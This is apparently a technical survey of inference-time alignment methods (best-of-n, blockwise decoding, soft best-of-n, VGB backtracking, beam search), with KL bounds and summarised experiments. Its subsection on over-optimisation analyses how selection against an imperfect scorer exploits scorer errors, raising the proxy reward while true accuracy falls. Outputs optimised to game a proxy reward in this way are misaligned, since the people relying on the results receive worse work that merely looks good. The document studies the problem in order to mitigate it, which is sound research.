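For a given KL divergence, the distribution with the highest expected reward is the base model reweighted by e^{r/β}, introduced in the previous section. Best-of-n reweights differently. A response at position u on the line from 0 to 1 becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, whatever the size of its reward. The two weightings agree only if

$$r = b + (n-1)\,\beta \log u$$

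where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this is the only case in which best-of-n exactly equals the optimum, assuming that no two samples have the same reward. Rewards must have a ceiling, and the amount by which a response falls short of it must follow an exponential distribution. Real rewards have no particular reason to do so.

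Best-of-n can still come very close to the optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, studied a simplified model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution and sums the reward over tokens. They gave the optimum a KL budget of δ nats per token and set n = e^{mδ}. As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero.

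This is because only the frequency of each token matters in this model. Among them, e^{mδ} samples are likely to include token frequencies that occur with a probability of about e^{−mδ}, but not much rarer ones. For long responses, the highest-reward frequencies within that range are those of the optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, if the reward is a sum of local terms.

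The theorem concerns only the divergence per token, so the total can still grow with length. The required n also rises exponentially with the total divergence. For 128 tokens, a divergence of 0.02 nats per token requires 13 samples, but 0.1 nats per token requires about 360,000. A single block of 16 tokens needs only about 5 samples at 0.1 nats per token, but the theorem is about very long sequences and guarantees little for a block that short.

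Yang and colleagues also tested best-of-n numerically, without the limit. With random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, it stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence was larger but still below 0.5 nats. A single-token block with a few plausible options is more like the second case, and errors from many such blocks can add up.

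Yang and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't assume independent tokens or additive rewards, so it applies to blockwise decoding. If a method stays within the optimum's KL budget and its expected reward is ε lower than the optimum's, it is at most ε/β nats from the optimum. A method with a nearly optimal tradeoff between reward and KL therefore produces nearly the optimal distribution, but the result doesn't show that blockwise decoding has such a tradeoff. Mudgal and colleagues note that blockwise decoding isn't designed to solve the optimisation problem for whole responses, and they justify it by the strong performance of best-of-n.

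### Reaching the same tradeoff with fewer samples

In a simple setting, short blocks can reach the optimum with far fewer samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a model whose tokens are independent and whose reward is the average of the token rewards. For example, suppose a response has 128 tokens, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the reward is the fraction that are good. The base model's average reward is then 0.5.

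With B = 1 and n = 2, each kept token is good with probability 3/4, so the expected reward is 0.75. Reaching 0.75 by choosing among complete responses takes far more samples, because about half the tokens are good in nearly every response. Gaining ε over the average takes at least roughly e^{2mε²} samples, or about 9 million here.

The tokenwise choices have a true divergence of 128 × 0.131, or 16.7 nats. No distribution with that divergence has a higher expected reward, because the optimum also makes each token good with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The short blocks therefore achieve the best possible tradeoff between reward and divergence, and they move far from the base model while generating only two responses' worth of text. Plotting the upper bound of 24.7 nats instead of the true divergence would make this optimal method look inefficient.

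### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-2 reaches the optimum exactly in this example because each token can only be good or bad. With three or more possible rewards it generally misses. The same paper introduces soft best-of-n to correct this. The program draws n candidates as usual, but then chooses among them at random, taking candidate i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

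As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when β is very large it becomes an ordinary sample from the base model. At any fixed β, the result approaches the optimum π* as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

where π_{n,β} is the distribution of the returned response. This divergence runs from the optimum to the sampler, the reverse of the direction that Yang and colleagues used. At β = 0.5 and n = 4 the bound is 0.35 nats. At β = 0.1 it takes about 55,000 candidates to bring the bound down to 0.1, because strong steering favours responses that the base model may seldom write.

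In an example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n stayed clearly below the optimal reward-KL curve until n reached about 50. Soft best-of-n followed the curve closely at every n, as long as β was not too small.

The temperature β also limits how far the output can drift from the base model. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proved that soft best-of-n is never further from the base model than the optimum for the same β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum's distance is less than 1/β, so at β = 1 each choice adds less than 1 nat, however many candidates the program draws. The bound for ordinary best-of-n passes 1 nat at n = 7. By the chain rule, a limit on each choice also limits the total over a sequence of blocks.

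Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence that a developer can estimate from the candidates' selection probabilities alone. The bound is log n minus the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over many sets of candidates. In a test with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the true divergence, the estimate followed it closely. The divergence was much larger when rare outputs had the high rewards than when common ones did. For ordinary best-of-n, one candidate has all the probability, so the estimate is log n and offers no improvement.

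The blockwise theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* assumes independent tokens and a block reward that averages token rewards between 0 and 1. It holds the target distribution fixed and asks how many candidates are enough to approach it. Let c be the variance of a single token's weight under the target, divided by the square of the weight's mean. Because the tokens are independent, the same ratio for a block of B tokens is (1 + c)^B − 1, and the divergence from the optimum for one block is at most

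$$\log\left(1 + \frac{(1+c)^B - 1}{n}\right)$$

The number of candidates needed to keep this small grows exponentially with block length. The published formula contains an algebra mistake that makes the number too small for blocks longer than one token, but the corrected number still grows exponentially.

In the example with good and bad tokens, a target of 0.75 gives good tokens three times the weight of bad ones, so c = 0.25. The bound guarantees that the whole 128-token response is within 1 nat of the optimum with 32 candidates per block at B = 1, 260 at B = 16 and about 1.5 trillion at B = 128. Fewer candidates may be enough in practice.

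The assumptions that tokens are independent and that their rewards add up strongly favour short blocks, because a token's value then doesn't depend on what follows and the scorer can score it exactly as soon as it appears. In real text, a block's value does depend on what follows, so the scorer's estimates are uncertain, and shorter blocks make the program rely on more of them.

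## Why can choosing more often give worse results?

When the scorer makes errors, choosing more often by using shorter blocks adds less and less reward, while the KL divergence keeps growing. If the errors are larger on short blocks, the reward can fall.

### A simple model of scorer error

The following model is this report's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose the final reward is the sum of contributions from m blocks. The contributions are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1/m, so the reward of an unsteered response has variance 1 for every m. For each block, the program draws n candidates. Each candidate's score is its contribution plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score.

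Let g_n be the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, which is 1.03 for n = 4. Scores have variance 1/m + s², so the highest of n scores is on average g_n√(1/m + s²). Only part of a high score is real, since a candidate can also score well because its error happened to be large. The real part is on average the contribution's share of the variance, (1/m)/(1/m + s²). Multiplying the two and adding up m blocks gives the expected gain over an unsteered response:

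$$G = m \cdot \frac{1/m}{1/m + s^2} \cdot g_n\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + s^2} = \frac{g_n}{\sqrt{1/m + s^2}}$$

The table uses n = 4. The KL values equal the upper bound from the previous section because candidates never repeat in this model and the same text always gets the same score.

| Number of blocks m | Gain, exact scorer (s = 0) | Gain, s = 0.5 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
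| 4 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 2.55 |
| 16 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 8.24 | 2.00 | 40.7 |

With an exact scorer, the gain is g_n√m, where m is the number of blocks. KL is proportional to m, so the gain is always 1.29 times the square root of the KL, whatever the number of blocks. (The best any method could do here is 1.41 times.) Adding blocks therefore increases the gain and the KL together, without requiring more sampled tokens.

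With s = 0.5, the gain cannot exceed g_n/s, or 2.06. Going from 16 blocks to 64 adds 0.16 to the reward and 30 nats to the KL divergence. Choosing once among 34 complete responses gives about the same KL divergence as choosing among 4 candidates at each of four blocks, but raises the gain from 1.46 to 1.87. It also requires more than eight times as many sampled tokens, so the better option depends on whether computation or distance from the base model is more tightly limited.

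If s stays the same, the gain never falls as m grows, but a scorer may well make larger errors on shorter blocks, which would raise s. By the formula, using more blocks makes the result worse whenever the increase in s² is larger than the decrease in 1/m. Going from 4 to 16 blocks makes the result worse if s rises from 0.5 to more than about 0.66. Going from 16 to 64 blocks, a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 is enough.

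This simplified model assumes that blocks don't affect one another, whereas in real text an early sentence changes what can follow. It also assumes that all blocks matter equally and that each new set of candidates is as varied as the last. Finally, it assumes that the scorer's errors are normal and independent, so the scorer has no consistent bias and never gives a bad block an absurdly high score.

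### Choices that cannot be undone

Blockwise best-of-n never returns to a block it has kept. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives a simple example of what can go wrong when a method can't revise earlier choices. A language model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". The standard method forbids every token that contains an "e" and otherwise samples as usual. One resulting sentence was about buying "hamburgars", because the rule blocked the correct ending after the model had begun the word, and the program could not go back and choose a different food.

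Early commitment can do harm even when the scorer is exact. The same paper constructs an example with 20-token responses made of 0s and 1s, which the base model writes at random. Any response that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/512. A response that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Without guidance, the base model writes those ten 0s once in 1,024 attempts, so the expected reward after 0 is 1/1,024, half of that after 1. The scorer therefore correctly rates 1 higher, and a program that follows it almost always ends up with 1/512. With B = 1 and n = 4, a program that kept the initial 0 would have produced all ten final 0s about 52% of the time, because the scorer would have given each correct token a higher score than the alternative.

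Choosing more often can give worse results because expected reward, unlike soft value, is calculated as if the guidance stops after the current block. Switching to soft value does not always help. The paper gives a similar example in which a search guided by exact soft values also discards the better opening.

Keeping one block also means that all later candidates share it. Best-of-n candidates differ from the first token onward, whereas in blockwise decoding the candidates for the last block differ only in how the response ends. If the opening has largely determined the outcome, choosing among those endings can improve it only a little. In the Gaussian model with four blocks, s = 0.5 and n = 4, the total gain drops from 1.46 when the blocks have equal variance to 1.12 when the first block accounts for 85% of the variance and the others for 5% each. In the second case, the last three choices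 together contribute only 0.28 of the 1.12 but still account for three quarters of the KL.

### How small errors build up

Small errors in a scorer's ratings of each prefix can accumulate until the output distribution is far from the intended one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows this for tokenwise guidance with an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no c. Ideal guidance would produce a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. Guidance then produces a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 100 letters this is hard to notice, because the expected surplus of a's is about half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters the surplus is nearly five standard deviations, and the output distribution hardly overlaps with the intended one. In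 general, the discrepancy grows with the error times the square root of the length.

Every response in this example is still correct, so the error distorts the distribution without lowering the reward. The same error has a larger effect on blockwise best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. With B = 1 and n = 4, the program chooses a over b whenever it draws both, even if the scorer overrates a by only a millionth. The program writes a 80% of the time and b 19%. In the remaining 1%, all four candidates are c, so the program has to keep one, which permanently ruins the response. Only 29% of 100-letter responses would avoid this.

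In a second example, the scorer is always one token late, so its score for a prefix is the correct value of the prefix without its last token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, and tokenwise guidance has no effect. Longer blocks are less affected by this error. With B = 16, the score still correctly accounts for the first 15 of the 16 tokens in a block.

Such delays are plausible in practice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reproduced one with trained scorers, on a task with binary digits in groups of four or five. In each group, the digits before the last had to contain an even number of 1s, and the last digit recorded whether they did. The scorers quickly learned to use that last digit, but took much longer to learn the even-number rule itself. They could therefore detect a mistake one step after the program made it.

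### Letting the program go back

A late score is still useful to a program that can delete text. The paper's proposed sampler, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), moves around the tree of partial responses. From a prefix y^t it can add a token or remove the last one. If V̂ is the scorer's estimate, the probabilities of the moves are proportional to these weights:

$$\text{add } z:\;\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^t)\,\hat{V}(x, y^t, z) \qquad\qquad \text{remove the last token}:\;\; \hat{V}(x, y^t)$$

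The first weight is the same as in ordinary tokenwise guidance, and only the second is new. If the scorer is exact, the weights for adding a token sum to V̂(x, y^t), so the program goes back half the time. If the scorer overrates a prefix, the program is more likely to go back. For example, if a prefix scores 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.2, the chance of going back is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the prefix scores 0.2 and its continuations average 0.6, the chance is 25%.

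The link between each prefix and its parent can be given a weight equal to the prefix's probability under the base model times its score. At every point, VGB follows the available links in proportion to their weights, so the long-run share of time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the total weight of the links that meet there. A complete response has only one link, so its share is proportional to its probability under the base model times its own score. If the program uses the true reward for complete responses, their relative frequencies in the long run are exactly right. Errors in the scores of unfinished text affect only how long the walk takes.

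The main theorem puts a limit on that time. Suppose every score for unfinished text is within a factor 1 + ε of the correct value, and the program has the true final reward. For a response of H steps, the walk then needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves to come close to the target distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. It may stop at an unfinished response, so the program may have to run it about H times, although a known modification removes this extra factor. Sampling the target exactly by generating and rejecting complete responses can take time that grows exponentially with H.

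A step can be a token or a block. For a response of 128 tokens, H² is 16,384 with single tokens and 64 with blocks of 16. However, each move takes longer with blocks, because the program has to draw candidates until it finds one with enough weight, and the number of draws can grow quickly with block length.

A second theorem doesn't require true final rewards, and it needs the scores to be accurate only on average over prefixes of responses from the target distribution. The guarantee is weaker in return: for most responses drawn from the target, VGB's probability of producing them isn't too much smaller than the target's. The number of moves grows with H⁵. Running best-of-n on a number of VGB samples proportional to H then gives an expected reward close to the target's.

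### Accuracy and variety in the bracket experiment

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n. A small language model had learned to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets, mostly square ones. When given an opening of 16 round brackets, it completed the sequence correctly only 2.8% of the time. Each method then made 3,000 attempts, guided by a scorer trained on 10,000 of the model's completions. Each table cell gives the share of blockwise best-of-n completions that were correct, followed by the number of different correct ones.

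| Block length | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% (79) | 97.5% (18) | 96.4% (3) | 92.6% (1) |
| 2 | 64.4% (78) | 88.0% (41) | 94.1% (10) | 93.6% (2) |
| 4 | 40.7% (103) | 72.6% (104) | 90.2% (53) | 92.4% (25) |
| 8 | 23.8% (105) | 49.2% (114) | 76.2% (98) | 89.9% (70) |
| 16 | 11.3% (73) | 20.6% (106) | 35.5% (116) | 58.4% (130) |

With n = 4, 8 or 16 candidates, accuracy rises every time the blocks get shorter. At n = 32 it levels off, and single-token blocks (B = 1) do no better than two-token blocks. With single-token blocks, raising n from 8 to 32 lowers accuracy by about five points, even though it takes four times as much computation. Variety falls more sharply than accuracy. At n = 32 and B = 1, all of the roughly 2,800 correct completions were the same string.

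VGB reached 93.2% accuracy with 137 different correct completions, in 393 steps on average. Blockwise best-of-8 on single tokens was more accurate and took only 136 steps, counted as sampled tokens. The simpler method is therefore better here for getting one correct answer, while VGB is better when the answers also have to vary. A version of VGB with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, reached 96.4% accuracy with 120 different completions in 78 steps, but in a separate test it reproduced the target distribution less faithfully than ordinary VGB. All the figures in the table come from one opening and one scorer.

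On the task with the late scorer, VGB found correct responses faster than tokenwise guidance, and its lead grew with length. On a more practical task, writing test cases for a Python function, VGB brought the distribution of test-case lengths closer to the target (an error of 70, against 92 for tokenwise guidance) but did not improve the mix of data types.

Later papers have built on VGB. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) proves that VGB is a special case of a more general random process that can rewind to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that fill in masked positions, where going back means masking a position again. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) relates VGB to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that keep several partial responses at once.

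### Keeping several partial responses

Delaying the choice between partial responses also protects against choosing badly. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed chunk-level beam search, which keeps W partial responses, called beams, instead of one. In each round, the base model writes K continuations of every beam, each one block long. The scorer ranks all WK results, and the program keeps the best W. When every response is finished, the program returns the highest-scoring one. With W = 1, this is blockwise best-of-n. With more beams, an opening that ranks second or third can survive for at least another round.

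Their scorer needs no special training on unfinished text. It uses two small language models, one tuned on human preferences (π_tuned) and the same model before that tuning (π_untuned), and scores a prefix by how much likelier the tuning has made it:

$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y^t \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y^t \mid x)$$

For a pair of models trained in the standard way, this difference tracks the soft value of the prefix. It may also be less prone to the error build-up described above. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that errors do not compound under tokenwise guidance if the scores are the exact values for some reward, even a slightly wrong one. A ratio between two language models automatically meets this condition, while a network trained to predict rewards generally does not. However, the proof requires the untuned model to be the base model being steered, but Zhou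 and colleagues usually steered a much larger one.

Zhou and colleagues tested different numbers of beams with 16 candidates per round and blocks of 5 tokens. A single beam with 16 continuations worked best for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. For summarising Reddit posts, 8 beams with 2 continuations each did better. They think this is because several beams help to avoid local optima. Short blocks worked best for the reviews, and blocks of intermediate length for the summaries. Tone depends largely on individual words, so an early score is a good guide to the final one, but a summary has to fit together as a whole.

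On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, the method raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The guidance came from 7-billion-parameter models whose own win rates were about 10%.

*TreeBoN* uses a similar search. It generates a set of first blocks, discards those with low scores, and generates several continuations of each remaining block. It repeats the last two steps until the responses are complete. It scores them with a weighted version of the same comparison between a tuned and an untuned model.

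Later results for beam search are less favourable. Lin and Zhang compared it with best-of-64 on two Llama models, using ordinary reward models as scorers. On the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search did slightly worse on all the tests of helpfulness and reasoning, for example 51.2% against 52.5% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. On the 3-billion-parameter model, fewer attacks succeeded with beam search (63.5% against 65.9%), and it did better on one of the two reasoning tests but worse on the other and on helpfulness. It was also the slowest of the six methods they timed. The scorer may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) reports that chunk-level beam search outperforms best-of-n but needs an effective value function, and a reward model for complete responses may not be one.

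More beams cannot correct a scorer that consistently ranks the wrong opening higher. In the example with 0s and 1s, 512 ten-token prefixes begin with 1, and all of them outscore every prefix that begins with 0, so a search with 512 beams still discards every good response. Wang and colleagues' comparison of beams with a single path, covered in the next section, gives some evidence of how often this happens with real text.

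### Over-optimisation with repeated choices

Huang and colleagues worked out how much the reward model's errors can cost ordinary best-of-n. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the base model, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Compare best-of-n with some better distribution of responses, and let C measure how rarely the base model produces the responses that this distribution favours. Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of that distribution's true reward by at most

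$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

provided n is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as n grows, because more samples are likelier to include a good response. The second comes from the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error on the chosen response can be up to nε², and its square root is √n ε. For ε = 0.05, this is 0.1 with 4 candidates and 0.4 with 64. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow this way. In the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a loss of around ε^{2/3}, where a better method could achieve a loss proportional to ε.

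The reasoning behind the second term also applies to blocks, but it gives a bound of little use. Each choice can make the kept block up to n times more likely, so m choices can make a response up to nᵐ times more likely. With 8 blocks and n = 4, that is a factor of 65,536, and for ε = 0.05 the bound on the loss is 12.8, even though the loss can't exceed 1. A scorer's accuracy on typical responses therefore doesn't guarantee its accuracy on the responses that repeated selection finds.

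*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that this obstacle is real and not just a weakness of the bound. A small mean squared error under the base model is enough for a good method to succeed at a single choice, but not for any method guided only by the scorer to succeed at a long series of choices. In the proof, the base model almost never writes a certain first token, which has probability one half under the ideal steered distribution. The scorer's average error is tiny because that token is so rare under the base model. After the token, however, every continuation of the same length gets the same score, so the scores contain no information about how to continue.

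Huang and colleagues propose a remedy for when the program makes a single choice. Instead of always taking the response with the highest reward, their method samples a response with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. However large n is, this limits how much likelier any response can become, and the guarantee on true reward does not weaken. If the method were applied block by block, the limit would hold for each choice, but the limits would multiply over the response.

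Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable result, that a well-tuned n is optimal for win rate, but it depends on a different measure of the reward model's error. They count how often the model ranks two responses from the base model in the wrong order, which suits best-of-n because it uses only the ranking. They also propose a variant that limits how much likelier a response can become, and its performance doesn't drop when n is too large. For blocks, the corresponding error would be the share of candidate pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly after the prefixes the program has kept, which accuracy on complete responses doesn't measure.

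*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, as selection gets stronger, the true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers settings such as n in best-of-n. Because the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, a developer can search for the best n efficiently. But changing the block length also changes which texts the scorer compares, so the true reward could have several peaks across block lengths.

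When scoring errors are rare but large, the risk might grow with the number of choices. Suppose one candidate in a hundred gets an absurdly high score, whatever its length. One choice among 4 candidates would pick such a candidate 4% of the time, and one choice among 64 would do so 47% of the time. Sixteen choices among 4 also involve 64 candidates, so 47% of responses would contain at least one such block. The damage might be smaller than with one choice among 64, since only a sixteenth of the response would be affected, or just as large if the rest of the response built on that block.

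Lin and Zhang argue that choosing repeatedly among a few segments is safer than choosing once among many complete responses, because small sets of candidates seldom reach the extreme scores where reward models go wrong. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew to 48, while the reward kept rising. Their method edits a response segment by segment, with fewer than ten attempts at each, and its accuracy kept improving with more attempts. But it also uses the reward model's gradients to propose new text, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of repeated selection. Without the gradients, the method becomes a segment-level best-of-n, and its accuracy was 52.9%, close to the 52.5% of best-of-64. In the bracket experiment, however, accuracy with single-token blocks was already falling between 8 and 16 candidates.

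## What do experiments with fixed block lengths show?

Published experiments have found different best block lengths. Blocks of 32 tokens did better than shorter ones in one experiment, 16 tokens did better than 64 or 256 in another, and 4,096 tokens did best in a third. Much of the variation comes from what the experiments held equal when comparing lengths. Longer blocks have done better at equal KL divergence from the base model, while shorter blocks, down to about 16 tokens, have usually done better with equal numbers of candidates. With equal computation, the best length depends on the base model, the scorer and the task.

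### Equal KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues ran the earliest tests. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model now several generations old, as both the base model and the starting point for their scorers. They increased n and plotted each setting's reward or win rate against the upper bound on its KL divergence.

One task rewarded long replies in Reddit conversations. Blockwise decoding with 6 candidates per block reached about the same average length and KL value as best-of-50, with about an eighth of the sampled text. The KL bound for a single choice is 2.93 nats with 50 candidates and 0.96 with 6, so the blockwise responses had about three blocks on average.

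Length is a favourable reward for this method because it is easy to measure and the CD-Q scorer predicted it well. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, an exact scorer gives nearly the same gain at a given KL divergence regardless of the number of blocks. A tie with best-of-n is therefore expected when the scorer is accurate.

Blockwise decoding did worse than best-of-n on two tasks with less certain rewards. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each steered response with one from the base model. Blockwise decoding raised the win rate substantially with either scorer, while tokenwise guidance did little better than methods that retrain the model. But neither blockwise version matched best-of-n at the same KL value. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts.

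Scorer errors would explain this pattern, but the two methods also used different scorers. Best-of-n ranked complete responses with the full reward model, while blockwise decoding ranked unfinished text with the less accurate scorers. Some of the gap may therefore come from the weaker scorer rather than the blocks.

The gap also disappeared when Mudgal and colleagues switched the base model to PaLM 2-XS and kept the old scorer. They present this as evidence that the scorer transfers to new models. It is still odd that blockwise decoding did better, relative to best-of-n, on a model the scorer had never been trained for.

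Another experiment started from a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. Blockwise decoding with n = 8 on this model was about 5 nats from the original model, half from the training and half from the decoding. It did about as well as blockwise decoding with n = 32 on the original model at the same total distance. Choosing one of 8 blocks adds at most 1.20 nats and choosing one of 32 adds at most 2.50, so both settings made only about two choices per response. With n = 4 on the trained model, blockwise decoding and best-of-n did equally well.

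Mudgal and colleagues then repeated the helpfulness and harmlessness test with several block lengths. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at a given KL value, and the longest blocks, at 32 tokens, did best. They did not try longer blocks because they expected the efficiency gains over best-of-n to vanish. Responses were only about two 32-token blocks long, so a much longer block might have covered the whole response.

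This comparison disadvantages short blocks for two reasons. The KL values are upper bounds, which are loosest for short blocks, and short blocks must use fewer candidates to stay at the same bound. For a response of 128 tokens, blocks of 32 tokens with n = 4 have a bound of 2.55 nats, while blocks of 8 tokens have a bound of 3.09 nats even with n = 2. The short-block setting would then sample half as much text as the long-block setting, so a lower win rate would not be surprising. The experiment shows that short blocks use up a KL budget faster, but not that they use computation less efficiently.

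Another experiment used response length as the reward and varied the block length with n fixed at 4, 8 or 16. At every n, blockwise decoding on the original model gave a better tradeoff between response length and KL divergence than best-of-n on a DPO-trained model, and the advantage grew with n. With an accurate scorer, a developer can therefore adjust the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence by changing the block length, without sampling more text.

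### Equal numbers of candidates

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that shorter blocks were better with n held equal. Their method is meant for several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when none may be neglected. They trained a value function for each objective with the same loss as CD-FUDGE. For each block, the method draws n candidates, finds weights that emphasise the objective on which the candidates do worst, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score.

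Son and colleagues steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts from HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 256 tokens. Their main measure is the worst-case reward, which is the lower of the rewards on the two objectives. As the blocks shrank from 256 tokens to 64 and then 16, the method beat the base model on this measure more often. The table gives the worst-case reward for the shortest and longest blocks, with their calculated KL bounds.

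| n | Reward, B = 16 | KL bound (nats) | Reward, B = 256 | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.87 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9.43 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 0.74 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 3.02 |

Blocks of 16 tokens do best in every row, and with n = 4 they beat best-of-16 sampling of complete responses. This advantage does not depend on the special weighting. With the two objectives weighted equally, which is ordinary blockwise best-of-n on an average score, blocks of 16 tokens with n = 4 reached 0.82, compared with 0.71 for best-of-16.

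At equal KL, however, long blocks get more reward in the same table. Best-of-16 has a bound of 3.02 nats and a reward of 0.80, while blocks of 16 tokens with n = 2 have a bound of 2.87 nats and a reward of 0.68. The bound of 3.02 also looks too high, since the formula gives 1.84 nats for a single choice among 16. With the lower figure, best-of-16 would have an even larger advantage, but it samples eight times as much text. As in the results of Mudgal and colleagues, short blocks therefore give more reward for the same computation, and long blocks give more reward for the same KL divergence.

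Much of the extra reward from short blocks may not be real improvement. Son and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted how often the lower of the two scores beat the base model's. With equal weights and n = 16, this happened 57.6% of the time for 16-token blocks and 57.0% for best-of-16. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two are effectively tied. Best-of-16 had one advantage, because it used the original reward models instead of value functions trained to predict their scores.

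The gap was larger with the worst-case objective. Blockwise decoding won 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.6% for best-of-16, which took the response with the highest worst-case reward. This version of best-of-n won more often with 8 candidates (54.2%), and Son and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward. Blockwise decoding and best-of-n also used different selection rules, so block length doesn't account for the whole difference.

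In a second experiment, Son and colleagues included shorter blocks. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with five objectives, n = 16 and responses of up to 128 tokens. They tried blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 tokens, and the worst-case reward improved most at 16 and 32. They suggest that with very short blocks, the value function can't reliably predict which candidate will lead to the higher reward. The HH-RLHF test could not have shown that blocks under 16 tokens help less, because its shortest block was 16 tokens.

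The bracket experiment in the previous section also used the same n for every block length, and single-token blocks were the most accurate for most values of n. But in that task one wrong symbol makes the whole response wrong, whereas a few tokens seldom determine the quality of ordinary prose.

### Equal computation

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, compared methods by the amount of computation they use. They measured length in steps, where a step is a stretch of a mathematical solution that ends with a blank line. Their algorithm, VG-Search (variable-granularity search), keeps W beams and checks them once every g steps. The number g is the granularity. Each round works as follows:

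1. Score all WK candidates with a process reward model and keep the best W.
2. Extend each kept candidate by g − 1 steps, using ordinary sampling.
3. Draw K alternatives for the next step of each.
4. Return to the first stage with the new set of WK candidates.

With g = 1, there is no second stage, and the algorithm is beam search with one step per block. With a larger g, it differs from blockwise best-of-n. If K = 4 and g = 3, for example, blockwise best-of-4 would generate four versions of all three steps and choose among them. VG-Search generates the first two steps once and four versions of only the third, so each three-step block requires 6 generated steps per beam instead of 12.

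Raising g thus reduces both the number of selections and the share of the text that has alternatives. Chen and colleagues preferred this design because earlier research had found little benefit in generating several steps ahead before choosing. A larger g also saves computation, which can be used for more beams. At equal computation, a larger g means a wider search with fewer checks, so these results don't directly give the best block length for blockwise best-of-n.

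The experiments used three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a scorer. The strongest base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for mathematics and was paired with a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters. The weakest was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that used the same scorer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell between them and used a larger scorer of 7 billion parameters.

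On MATH-500, the strong model reached its highest accuracy with g = 3, about 4 percentage points above its best with g = 1. With g = 3, it also reached about 88% using a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with g = 1. The middle model did best with g = 2, and g = 4 was clearly worse. The weak model did best with a check at every step.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong model can write longer correct stretches unaided, while a weak one needs frequent correction. The strong and weak models shared a scorer, which makes their results fairly comparable, but they came from different families, received different prompts, and may have taken steps of different lengths. The result for the middle model is harder to interpret because it also used a different scorer.

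Another reason for checking less often is that the scores often change very little. With one process reward model, more than half of the changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score's range. A check that gives nearly the same score as the last one uses computation but adds little information.

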